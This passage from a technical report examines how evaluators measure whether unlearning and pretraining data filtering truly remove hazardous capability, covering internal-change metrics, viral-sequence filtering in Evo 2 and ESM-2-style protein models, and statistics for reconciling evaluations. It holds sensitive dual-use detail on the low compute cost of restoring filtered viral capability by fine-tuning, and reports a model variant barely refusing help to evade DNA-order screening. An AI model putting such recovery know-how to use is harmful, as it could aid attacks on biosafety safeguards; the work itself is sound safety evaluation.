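The size of that deeper effect is uncertain because it depends on how well the intervention removes the noise. Using a similar method, Łucki and colleagues recovered their RMU model's full WMDP-Bio score when they could use the base model to find the right directions, but only part of it when they couldn't. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* also reports partial recovery in the RMU version of Llama. Such a result may mean only that the evaluator removed the wrong direction.

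Suppressing activations can also make a capability look more thoroughly removed than it is. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into more interpretable features, to find a French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3. Suppressing that feature stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. By analogy, a model that can no longer write a laboratory procedure might still be able to find mistakes in one.

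### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal signs that forgetting would last. It calls forgetting reversible if brief relearning restores the lost performance, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins what the model should have kept. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that isn't catastrophic.

Their main summary measure comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the original model's activations vary most. For each of the model's L layers, they measure how far unlearning moved the average activation along the first two directions, d₁ and d₂:

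mean PCA distance = (1/L) · Σ √(d₁² + d₂²)

They also measure whether the main direction has turned. Centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, measures whether inputs that the original model represented similarly still have similar representations in the altered model. Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

In one experiment, the researchers used gradient ascent on Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, to handle 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They then retrained the model on that material, called the forget set. The learning rate controls how much each step changes the weights. Accuracy figures are percentages on the forget set, where the original model scored 78.9%.

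| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 80.8 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 80.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05 | 133 | 2.1 |

Accuracy collapsed in all three models, but the PCA distance distinguished the one that wouldn't recover. That model had also lost nearly all its accuracy on retained material, so the measure detected severe general damage rather than a clean removal. Its much higher learning rate would also have been a warning.

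The same distance can mean different things in different models. Gradient ascent moved Qwen3-14B by 40, and relearning still raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 77.0%. NPO moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only 1.26, but relearning raised its accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%. An evaluator therefore can't apply one model's threshold to another.

Whether forgetting counts as reversible also depends on which text is used for relearning, and how much. Another Yi-6B model scored 0% after unlearning, and neither quantization nor any of the prompts that Xu and colleagues tried raised this above 0.03%. Relearning on a tenth of the forget set brought it to 67.3%, while the same amount of retain-set text brought it only to 0.05%. With ten times as much text, the retain set restored 75.9% and unrelated text 65.7%. An evaluator who had tried only the smaller amount of retain-set text would have called the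 forgetting irreversible.

Some of the recovery after training on forget-set text may be information the model learned from that text, which Feng and colleagues call information injection. Training on unrelated text may have repaired the damaged model's general ability. Without a reference model that never saw the forget set, the study can't show how much of the 65.7% reflects memory.

Xu and colleagues did find one case of "seemingly irreversible", non-catastrophic forgetting. They used WAGLE, which limits unlearning to the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after relearning on unrelated text. But accuracy on retained material also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They also didn't report results for this model after relearning on forget-set text. In their main experiments, a tenth of that text had been enough to restore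 performance.

### How far the unlearning reached

Unlearning should disturb the target more than the subjects around it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, developed a way to check this from the weights. For each weight i, they calculate how strongly the model's loss on a body of text responds to a small change in that weight:

Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

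They then compare the list of these sensitivities before and after unlearning:

ΔCoFi = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖ × 100%

CoFi stands for Concept Fisher, after Fisher information. They calculate the change on the forget text, on adjacent text covering knowledge the model should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia. For WMDP, the adjacent text is general bioscience and programming material. The adjacency gap is the change on the forget text minus the change on the adjacent text, so a positive gap means that unlearning had a larger effect on the forget text.

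TRIAGE uses these changes to assign each unlearned model to the first class that fits:

- No-op: all three changes are below 1.5%.
- Globally destructive: the change on general text is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two.
- Partially localised: the forget text changed more than the adjacent text.
- Collateral dominant: the adjacent text changed at least as much as the forget text.

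A second measure, CHess, tracks how the curvature of the loss changes, but it doesn't affect the class.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied TRIAGE to 12 unlearning methods and four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They used the benchmarks WMDP, TOFU and MUSE (which tests memory of news and books). They found that models with similar forgetting scores could have changed very differently inside. The table compares two methods on Llama-3.1-8B: Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, and LoKU+FILA, which uses Fisher information to choose its starting point.

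| Measure (per cent) | Adaptive-RMU | LoKU+FILA |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio accuracy (base model: 69.8) | 26.9 | 23.4 |
| Change on forget text | 6.43 | 14.21 |
| Change on adjacent text | 6.62 | 14.41 |
| Change on general text | 0.50 | 12.20 |
| Accuracy on general subjects (base model: 65.7) | 61.4 | 25.3 |
| WMDP-Bio accuracy after relearning | 68.7 | 24.8 |

Adaptive-RMU and LoKU+FILA both brought WMDP-Bio accuracy close to chance, and their adjacency gaps are almost identical, at −0.19 and −0.20. They differ in how much the model changed on general text. For Adaptive-RMU, that change is 0.50, which is 0.08 of the larger of the other two changes (6.62), so the model is collateral dominant. For LoKU+FILA, it is 12.20, which is 0.85 of the larger of the other two (14.41), so the model is globally destructive.

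Relearning on 50 documents from the forget set brought the Adaptive-RMU model's R to about 98% and left the LoKU+FILA model's R at about zero. LoKU+FILA had broken the model, though an evaluator who looked only at recovery would conclude that it was far more robust. But accuracy on general subjects already shows the damage and is easier to measure. TRIAGE took two to three hours for each model of this size.

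The adjacency gap adds more, because evaluators often don't test neighbouring subjects, but it can be too noisy to separate similar methods. RMU was the only method classed as partially localised on Llama-3.1-8B, with a gap of +1.01, but the change on adjacent text alone has a margin of error of 1.19. For biology alone, the gap is −0.05 when calculated from one table in the paper and +0.85 in another. The evidence that RMU is better targeted than Adaptive-RMU on this model is therefore weak.

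The class also depends on the model. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localised on both Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore treat a class as describing a single unlearning run, so evaluators have to measure it again for each new model or forget set.

When unlearning barely changes a model's internals, it is hard to tell without behavioural tests whether it worked. Most runs on TOFU produced almost no internal change. The models learn TOFU's facts in a short round of fine-tuning, so removing them may not require much change, but a method that failed completely would look the same.

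### When internal and behavioural results diverge

To see whether TRIAGE agrees with ordinary tests, Ataee and Triantafillou calculated a second adjacency gap from accuracy, subtracting the percentage drop on related MMLU subjects from the percentage drop on WMDP. The two gaps had opposite signs for four of the 12 methods, and their correlation across all 12 was −0.13, which is effectively zero.

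One of the four was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer some responses over others. It had the most negative internal gap of all 12 methods, changing the model's internals by 17.8% on the adjacent text and only 7.6% on the forget text. But accuracy fell more on the forget questions (9.3%) than on the adjacent ones (6.6%). DPO therefore looks poorly targeted by the internal measure but slightly selective by accuracy.

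When CoFi and the questions disagree, Ataee and Triantafillou recommend further behavioural or relearning tests rather than treating the disagreement as a failure of either measure. CoFi may have detected a disturbance that doesn't yet affect the model's answers, or the questions may have missed real damage. No one knows where the knowledge lies in the weights, so there is no independent standard for deciding which is right.

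The behavioural evidence in this case is limited. The scores on adjacent questions move in steps of 2.5 points for biology and 5 points for computer security, which implies only 40 and 20 questions. DPO's 6.6% fall would then amount to three questions. On a larger set, the DPO model answered 70 of 100 computer security questions correctly, compared with 79 to 82 for three methods that barely changed the model. This suggests that the smaller test understated the damage DPO did.

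### Large changes without lasting removal

In the relearning test on Llama-3.1-8B, models with larger internal changes on the forget text tended to regain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 11 models. A larger change therefore did not appear to mean that more knowledge was permanently removed.

A model can regain only what it has lost, so the correlation doesn't show that large changes are easier to reverse. DPO had lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy only to 64.1%, which left little to recover. After relearning, the RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) and DPO models all scored between 68.7% and 69.8%, compared with 69.8% for the base model. The size of the internal change was therefore almost no help to an evaluator in predicting whether these models' forgetting would last.

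The 50 documents came from the forget set, so they may have reintroduced some of the answers. But they raised the no-op models' WMDP-Bio scores by less than a point, which suggests they contained little that wasn't already in the base model.

Results on Zephyr-7B give two more reasons for caution. Adaptive-RMU changed that model enough to count as partially localised, yet the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 63.9%. Gradient ascent was classed as globally destructive and left the model at chance, but relearning restored an average of 16.5 points across biology and cybersecurity. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent was also classed as globally destructive, but relearning restored nothing.

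Researchers could learn how far to trust internal measures by trying them on models known to contain or lack particular knowledge. Deeb and Roger built a model that appeared to forget birthdays still stored in its frozen layers, and the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* were trained without most of the hazardous text. If a probe gave similar results for hidden facts and facts never learned, it couldn't settle a disagreement about whether unlearning removed the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou checked that TRIAGE doesn't report changes where there are none, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show it finds the right location.

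## Biological sequence models: one safeguard, different verdicts

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of human language. A genome language model reads DNA as text written in a four-letter alphabet and learns to predict the next letter. A protein language model reads sequences of the 20 common amino acids, and often learns by filling in ones that its trainers have hidden. To predict well, a model has to learn which changes a gene or protein can tolerate and still work. Researchers use these models to find disease-causing mutations and design new proteins.

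The same ability could help someone alter a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish the weights of these models. Some developers therefore leave viral sequences out of the training data. Researchers have reached very different conclusions about how well this data filtering works.

### What Evo 2 leaves out

Evo 2 is a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute and the chip company NVIDIA. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the model learned from more than 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The training data included bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. For safety reasons, the developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

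In *Evo 2*, a later progress report from Arc Institute, the developers say they confirmed that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When they tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

These findings describe the model as released, but fine-tuning can add capability. In the same report, the developers fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of related bacteriophage genomes and used it to design bacteriophages. They tested 285 of these designs, and 16 could reproduce and attack their target bacteria. Evo 2's original training data already included bacteriophages, so fine-tuning might do less for the viruses missing from that data.

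### Comparison with an unfiltered model

A filtered model may do poorly on viruses because of the filtering, or because viral sequences are hard for any model. The best check is to compare it with an otherwise identical model trained with the viruses left in. Researchers testing Evo 2 had no such model, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained both kinds from scratch. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and trained models at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

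They tried up to four filters at each size. The narrowest removed proteins from families of human-infecting viruses (0.11% of the training sequences). The broadest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms (4.8%). The table's second column shows how much the broadest filter increased the model's loss on viral proteins, in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The last two columns show the computing cost of undoing that filter by fine-tuning, at the team's rate of $4 per hour for an H100, a powerful AI chip.

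| Weights | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Cost to recover sequence prediction | Cost to recover mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because, as size increased, the unfiltered models improved faster on viruses than the filtered ones did. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by less than 0.01 nats at every size. Each result comes from a single training run, but the trend is consistent across all five sizes.

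For mutation prediction, the model gives each change a score:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

The team then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and laboratory measurements. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and guessing gives about 0. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements but barely changed it across 186 non-viral sets. Models with 150 million weights or fewer showed no significant drop.

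Filtering therefore worked selectively, but much of the capability remained. On one group of viral measurements, the largest model with the broadest filter had a correlation of 0.141, and the published figures imply about 0.26 for the unfiltered model. With the unfiltered model as the base and zero as chance, the residual fraction R is about 55%, before any attempt to recover the lost capability.

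### What probes find in a filtered model

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that Evo 2's activations may already contain useful knowledge about viruses despite the filtering. Their framework, BioRiskEval, tests how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence.

Evo 2's own mutation scores were almost unrelated to the laboratory results, with an average correlation of 0.034. The team then trained a linear probe on the model's activations, using 5,600 labelled mutations from 14 experiments, and tested it on about 148,500 others from the same experiments. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159, close to that of a version of ESM-2 trained on viruses as well as other organisms.

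The probe may have learned much of this from the labelled examples. As a control, Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that they describe as not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's score was 52.8% higher than Llama's, which puts Llama's at about 0.10, or roughly two thirds of Evo 2's. The rest of Evo 2's score may reflect general knowledge of how genes work, which the filter was never meant to remove.

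The virulence test gave a larger difference. The team trained a probe on 37 influenza strains with known virulence in mice and tested it on 332 others. The best correlation was 0.46 for Evo 2 and about 0.26 for Llama. This is better evidence that Evo 2's activations contain something useful, but influenza strains are often closely related. If Evo 2 is good at recognising related DNA, the probe could match a new strain to a similar one in its training examples, even if Evo 2 hadn't learned what makes influenza virulent.

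Neither test shows how much filtering removed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to probe. Maiwald and colleagues had an unfiltered model for a similar test. They trained a probe to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other, using only 20 non-viral proteins so that the probe couldn't learn about viruses from its examples. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from training lowered the probe's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and slightly raised it on non-viral ones. Filtering evidently removes some information from the model's internals as well as its output.

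### What fine-tuning brings back

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses and measured its perplexity, the usual score for sequence prediction:

perplexity = exp(average loss per letter)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. For DNA, it is 4 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

In two experiments, the researchers held out one viral species and fine-tuned the model on other species in the same genus, the next grouping above species. Within 50 steps, perplexity on the held-out species fell to about the level of harmless DNA from Evo 2's original training. This took 0.72 hours of H100 time, or about $3 at $4 per hour.

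Recovery was much weaker when they held out a whole genus and fine-tuned on the rest of its family. In one family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement. The quick recovery therefore depended on having close relatives of the missing virus.

Fine-tuning Evo 2 on a broad range of viruses took 28.9 hours of H100 time, or about $116, and raised its correlation for mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164. That is near the level of ESM-2, but ESM-2 is a weak standard, since Maiwald and colleagues note that it does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models. After fine-tuning, R is 96% if an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.17, but 41% if it would have scored 0.40.

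In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) used far fewer sequences. They fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses and another on 181 bacteriophage genomes, as a control for the effects of fine-tuning itself. The table gives the median perplexity on the 110 human viruses and on 12 more that neither copy was trained on.

| Version of Evo 2 | 110 human viruses | 12 unseen human viruses |
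|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |
| Guessing | 4 | 4 |

The fall to 2.16 mainly shows that the model memorised the genomes it trained on. On the unseen viruses, the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was small and not statistically significant.

Black and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognise mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape antibodies, though none of the models had trained on that virus. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses ranked an escape mutation above another mutation 59% of the time. The other two copies did no better than chance (50%), while EVEscape, a specialised tool, did so about 80% of the time.

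They conclude that fine-tuning can get around data exclusion. Their results support the weaker claim that a small set of viral genomes may bring back a little capability. They also shortened the stretch of DNA that Evo 2 could read at once, from a million letters to 4,096, which may have hidden some of its ability.

The ESM-2 study gives the clearest estimate of the effort needed for recovery because it measures recovery against a definite target, the score of an unfiltered model of the same size. Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins brought models of every size to that target on average, for both sequence and mutation prediction, though a few individual sets of measurements fell short. It also slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins.

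Recovery took little training partly because there was little material to learn. If viral proteins are about as long as others, the unfiltered model saw roughly 2.8 billion tokens of them, counting repeats. The largest filtered model caught up after 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, or about 30% to 45% of that amount. This large share suggests that the filtered model was mostly learning the material anew.

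The verdicts on filtering are therefore largely compatible. Arc Institute's claim that Evo 2 is weak on human viruses describes the released model, whereas Maiwald and colleagues' conclusion that filtering is "not durable" is about how much work it takes to recover the capability. Evo 2 is much less helpful with human viruses as released than after fine-tuning on their close relatives. The probe results are harder to reconcile. Wei and colleagues interpret them as knowledge that survived filtering, but nobody can tell how much survived without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

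### Why $80 is not the price for a language model

The figure of about $80 covers only computing. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, which is reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is public. For a filtered language model, O'Brien and colleagues thought collecting the right text could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The cost of computing alone doesn't distinguish the two cases very well. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and infer that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100. But $50 is the cost of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried, not of full recovery.

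The sequence models are also much smaller than leading language models. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and the larger protein models also needed more tokens. Restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000 if it needed only as many tokens as the 3-billion-weight model. Many attackers could still afford that, so finding the data is likely to be the greater obstacle.

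An attacker may be able to recover part of the capability without the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model using only laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. On a separate set of viral measurements, fine-tuning closed only 33% of the gap.

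The recovery budget also includes skill, which may be getting easier to obtain. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models help people remove safeguards from biological models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them when the weights and data are public.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to train them on dangerous tasks. They are somewhat encouraged that their models learned little about one viral family from the others. Such controls could work for unpublished sequences, but they can't withdraw those already in public databases.

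### Whether viral scores measure a hazard

An average over viral proteins can hide large differences between viruses. In the largest ESM-2-style model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the damage to sequence prediction from removing all viral proteins from the training data. In the 650-million-weight model, the same filter increased the loss by 0.36 nats for human viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. The increase was only 0.07 nats for listed viruses other than influenza A, and 0.008 for influenza A. The unfiltered models were best at predicting retroviruses, so filtering could worsen those predictions the most.

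Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet connects these scores to biological risk. A better perplexity score may not even mean better performance on other viral tasks. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on influenza sequences, its perplexity dropped sharply within 100 steps, but its best virulence correlation rose by only about 5%. They think the correlations are still too modest for anyone to exploit Evo 2 easily.

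Black and colleagues are less reassured by low scores. An attacker can tolerate many failed designs, so a model that usually predicts viruses badly but occasionally produces a workable new one could be more dangerous than a model with a better average. But the specialised tool's much better result on antibody escape suggests that fine-tuning Evo 2 adds little to what an attacker can already do on that task. Black and colleagues reply that one fine-tuned model might help with many other tasks they didn't test.

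None of the three studies tested whether a fine-tuned model could design a working human virus. Arc Institute's "effectively random" result applies only to the model as released. Black and colleagues want evaluations sensitive enough to rule out specific harms, and say that any laboratory tests of a model's predictions should take place in a secure setting, with safe substitutes for dangerous organisms.

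## Combining conflicting results into one estimate

When two evaluators report very different amounts of residual capability, averaging their figures is rarely the right response. Usually they have measured different things, so the average describes neither. It is better to work through some checks in order, because an early one may explain the whole difference:

1. Confirm that everyone tested the same checkpoint (one saved version of a model's weights) in the same configuration.
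2. Confirm that they estimated the same quantity, with the same questions, scoring rule and recovery budget.
3. Work out how large a difference chance could produce.
4. Treat each failed attempt to draw out the capability as a lower bound, and confirm the best success on fresh questions.
5. Separate what a recovery test taught the model from what it uncovered.
6. Report a range for whatever disagreement is left.

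Only a difference that survives the first three checks is a disagreement about the model.

### Whether everyone tested the same model

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio tested several variants of it that shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. One test asked for help getting past the safety screening of DNA orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the refusal rates. The classifiers are separate programs that block dangerous biology requests.

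| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Biology classifiers off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |
| "Railfree" (no biological safeguards) | 0% |

OpenAI supplied the updated variant after SecureBio reported the first variant's low refusal rate. Two evaluators could therefore both have been correct in reporting refusal rates of 2% and 100% for "GPT-6.2 Astra with classifiers off" if they tested it about a week apart.

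The refusal rates are also almost no guide to what the model knows. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the same screening test that the production variants always refused. On a separate virology test, four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered. As far as the report shows, OpenAI had not used unlearning on this model, but an evaluator who tests an unlearned model behind a classifier may mistake the classifier's effect for the effect of unlearning.

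Evaluators of a downloadable model can check that they have the same weights by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from the file. They should also compare the numerical precision and chat format they used, since either can change how much an unlearned model reveals.

With a private model, outsiders depend on what the developer tells them. SecureBio saw several checkpoints of the model covered in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The report gives results for the checkpoint that SecureBio was told represented the launch candidate, and for a railfree version. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to disclosing which configurations it had for each evaluation, and to saying so if its access was too limited to assess something. Nobody can reconcile SecureBio's results with another evaluator's without that record.

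### Whether they measured the same thing

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 four-option questions and gets 6 of the other 10 right. An evaluator who leaves out refusals, as SecureBio did for its virology scores, reports 60%. An evaluator who marks refusals wrong reports 6%. One who credits each refusal with the 25% expected from guessing, as Jang and colleagues did, reports 28.5%. If the evaluators kept the model's answers, they can rescore them all under one rule in a few minutes.

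Other differences are harder to find. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a large open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and two of them used the same examples. Singapore still got 89.9%, while the American institute got 96.4%.

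The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to their evaluation programs, which extracted the final answer differently and let the model write different amounts of text. After the fixes, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

A second gap came instead from differences in how the institutes prompted the model. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, they scored answers by F1, which combines how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the correct answer it included. The British institute used basic instructions and no examples and got 73.3%. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5%. The American institute spent more time refining its prompt, had the model reason before answering, and got 82.7%. All three scores were correct measurements at different levels of elicitation. The institutes reported how performance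 varied across their approaches, which is more informative than any single score.

Different recovery budgets can also explain results that seem to conflict. A larger budget never lowers the highest score an attack can reach, so if one evaluator recovers 36% with 60 texts and another recovers 62% with 1,000, both results may lie on the same recovery curve. If the evaluator with the smaller budget gets the higher score, the other evaluator's attack was probably weak, provided both used the same kind of text.

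### How much difference chance can produce

A test contains only some of the questions that experts could have written, so its score would change somewhat with a different set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to calculate the uncertainty. For questions marked right or wrong,

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. At a score of 30%, the margin is about 2.5 points on WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions and about 14 points on a set of 40. If the base model scores 64%, a 30% score gives a residual fraction R of 13%, but on the smaller set the true value could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 50%.

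The formula assumes that the questions are independent. A model that has unlearned one virus may miss every question about it, so an evaluator learns less from ten such questions than from ten on different subjects. Miller's correction for related questions made the margin three times as wide on one reading test.

Two evaluators who use the same questions can compare their results much more precisely, because neither of them happened to get an easier set. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which looks at the difference on each question:

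standard error = √(variance of the differences / n)

For example, suppose a model scores 30% on WMDP-Bio in evaluator A's run and 34% in evaluator B's. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so it could almost be due to chance. But suppose we compare the runs question by question, using the records, and find that they differ on only 91 questions, of which B's run got 71 right and A's got 20. The margin of error is then only 1.5 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

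If both evaluators run the same weights on the same prompts and take the most probable letter as the model's answer, there is no randomness in the answers. Their scores should match almost exactly, so even a one-point gap suggests that they did something differently.

Evaluators can also calculate in advance whether a test has enough questions. In Miller's example, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models four times out of five. Under the same assumptions, a 40-question test would reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

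### Separating the evaluator from the model

When several evaluators test several models, comparing them two at a time wastes information. A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates all the differences together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It can estimate the effects of testing conditions as well as those of the AI model and the subject, and a term for the evaluator fits in the same way:

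log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + αₘ + βᵢ + γₑ

Here p is the probability that model m answers item i correctly when evaluator e runs the test. The left-hand side is the log odds of a right answer, a scale on which effects can add without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1. The log odds equal an overall level μ plus amounts for how capable the model is, how easy the item is, and how well this evaluator tends to elicit right answers from any model. If the evaluator's amount, γₑ, is 0.5, a 30% chance of a right answer rises to 41%. For four-option questions, the equation also needs a floor at 25%, because a model that knows nothing would still guess right about a quarter of the time.

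The model is hierarchical because it treats the evaluator effects as draws from one distribution and estimates how widely they spread. It then moves each noisy estimate towards the average, which is called partial pooling, and the estimates based on the least data move furthest. For example, a surprising result moves a long way if it comes from 40 questions but hardly at all if it comes from 1,273.

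Partial pooling also stops the largest test from dominating. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. Their model puts overall performance midway between its performance on the two subjects. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pairs scores by item, then applies the same framework to check whether stopping an evaluation early would have changed its conclusions.

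If each evaluator tests a different AI model, the method can't separate the model's effect on the score from the evaluator's, so at least some evaluators have to test the same models on the same items. With only two or three evaluators, the estimate of how much they differ will also be very uncertain. The equation assumes that a skilled evaluator raises every model's score by a similar amount in log odds, which is doubtful for unlearned models because an attack designed for RMU may do little to a model unlearned with NPO.

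Under one of the framework's rules, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two AI models perform equally if the narrower of their two 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule can mislead when an interval is wide only because the test was short. A score of 30% on 40 questions has an interval of roughly 16% to 44%, which would contain a precise result of either 20% or 40%. Agreement of this kind mainly shows that the shorter test had too few questions to distinguish the models.

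Like evaluators, graders can differ. *UK AISI's LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework that lets evaluators answer their main research question and estimate the reliability of language-model graders at the same time, so they don't need a separate study of the grader first.

### Why one success can outweigh many failures

Statistical pooling assumes that results scatter on both sides of the true value, but elicitation results tend to fall below it. A poor prompt or a badly chosen training setting makes the score too low, and no equally common mistake makes a model show knowledge it lacks.

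Suppose five evaluators attack the same model within the same recovery budget and get 29%, 30%, 31%, 33% and 62%. If the 62% is valid, the capability available within that budget is at least 62%, and the average of 37% understates it. The other four results are consistent with this because each is only a lower bound. They do suggest that the successful attack takes skill or luck, which raises the expected effort needed to recover the capability.

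The more likely an attack is to find hidden knowledge, the more its failure suggests that the knowledge is gone. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model contains hidden knowledge. If the attack finds such knowledge 80% of the time when it exists and never gives a false positive, a failure lowers that probability to 17%. If the attack finds it only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 44%. Evaluators can estimate these rates by trying the attack on models known to contain hidden knowledge, such as the one Deeb and Roger built. Ten failures by similar attacks shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence, because the attacks probably failed for the same reason.

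### Why the best of many attempts looks too good

Taking the highest score biases the estimate upward. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will sometimes score above 25% by luck, and an evaluator who tries many prompts and keeps the best result will keep one of those lucky scores.

If 20 prompts each produce a fresh set of random guesses, the best of them will score about 27% on average on 1,273 questions, which biases the estimate only slightly. On 40 questions, the best will average about 38%. With a base score of 64%, that gives an R of about 33% for a model that has none of the tested knowledge left. The bias is smaller when the prompts leave most of the model's answers unchanged, because the attempts then share many of the same lucky and unlucky guesses.

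Evaluators can avoid mistaking luck for recovered capability by choosing the best attack on one set of questions and measuring it on a separate set. Only a real recovery carries over to the new questions. For a recovery test, this means keeping the fine-tuned weights and testing those same weights again. Repeating the fine-tuning instead measures how often the attack works. An attack that succeeds in only one of five runs can still leave an attacker with a fully capable model, as happened with TAR.

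Evaluators should report the score on the fresh questions, with its own margin of error. An evaluator who has no questions to spare should at least say how many attempts the best one was picked from. Evaluators often leave this number out, which makes a reported maximum very hard to interpret.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, but they resemble the published results for RMU. An evaluator has confirmed that all the tests used the right checkpoints and the same 1,273 four-option questions, and that nobody used those questions to choose the attacks.

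| Measurement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Base model | 64% |
| Unlearned model, best prompt test | 31% |
| Unlearned model, after fine-tuning | 62% |
| Never-exposed model, after the same fine-tuning | 40% |

The base model scores 39 points above chance, so the residual fractions are

as released: (31 − 25) / 39 ≈ 15%

within the recovery budget: (62 − 25) / 39 ≈ 95%

The first figure has a margin of sampling error of about 7 percentage points and the second about 9, or less if the evaluator pairs the scores by question, so chance can't explain the gap. Both figures are right, but they measure different quantities, and their average of 55% doesn't estimate either one.

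The never-exposed model is the control for what the fine-tuning taught. If old and new knowledge simply add, the part of the recovery that comes from hidden knowledge is

(62 − 40) / 39 ≈ 56%

But subtracting the answers that fine-tuning taught the never-exposed model probably understates how much was hidden, because the unlearned model may still have had some of them. Teaching the unlearned model those answers again adds nothing to its score.

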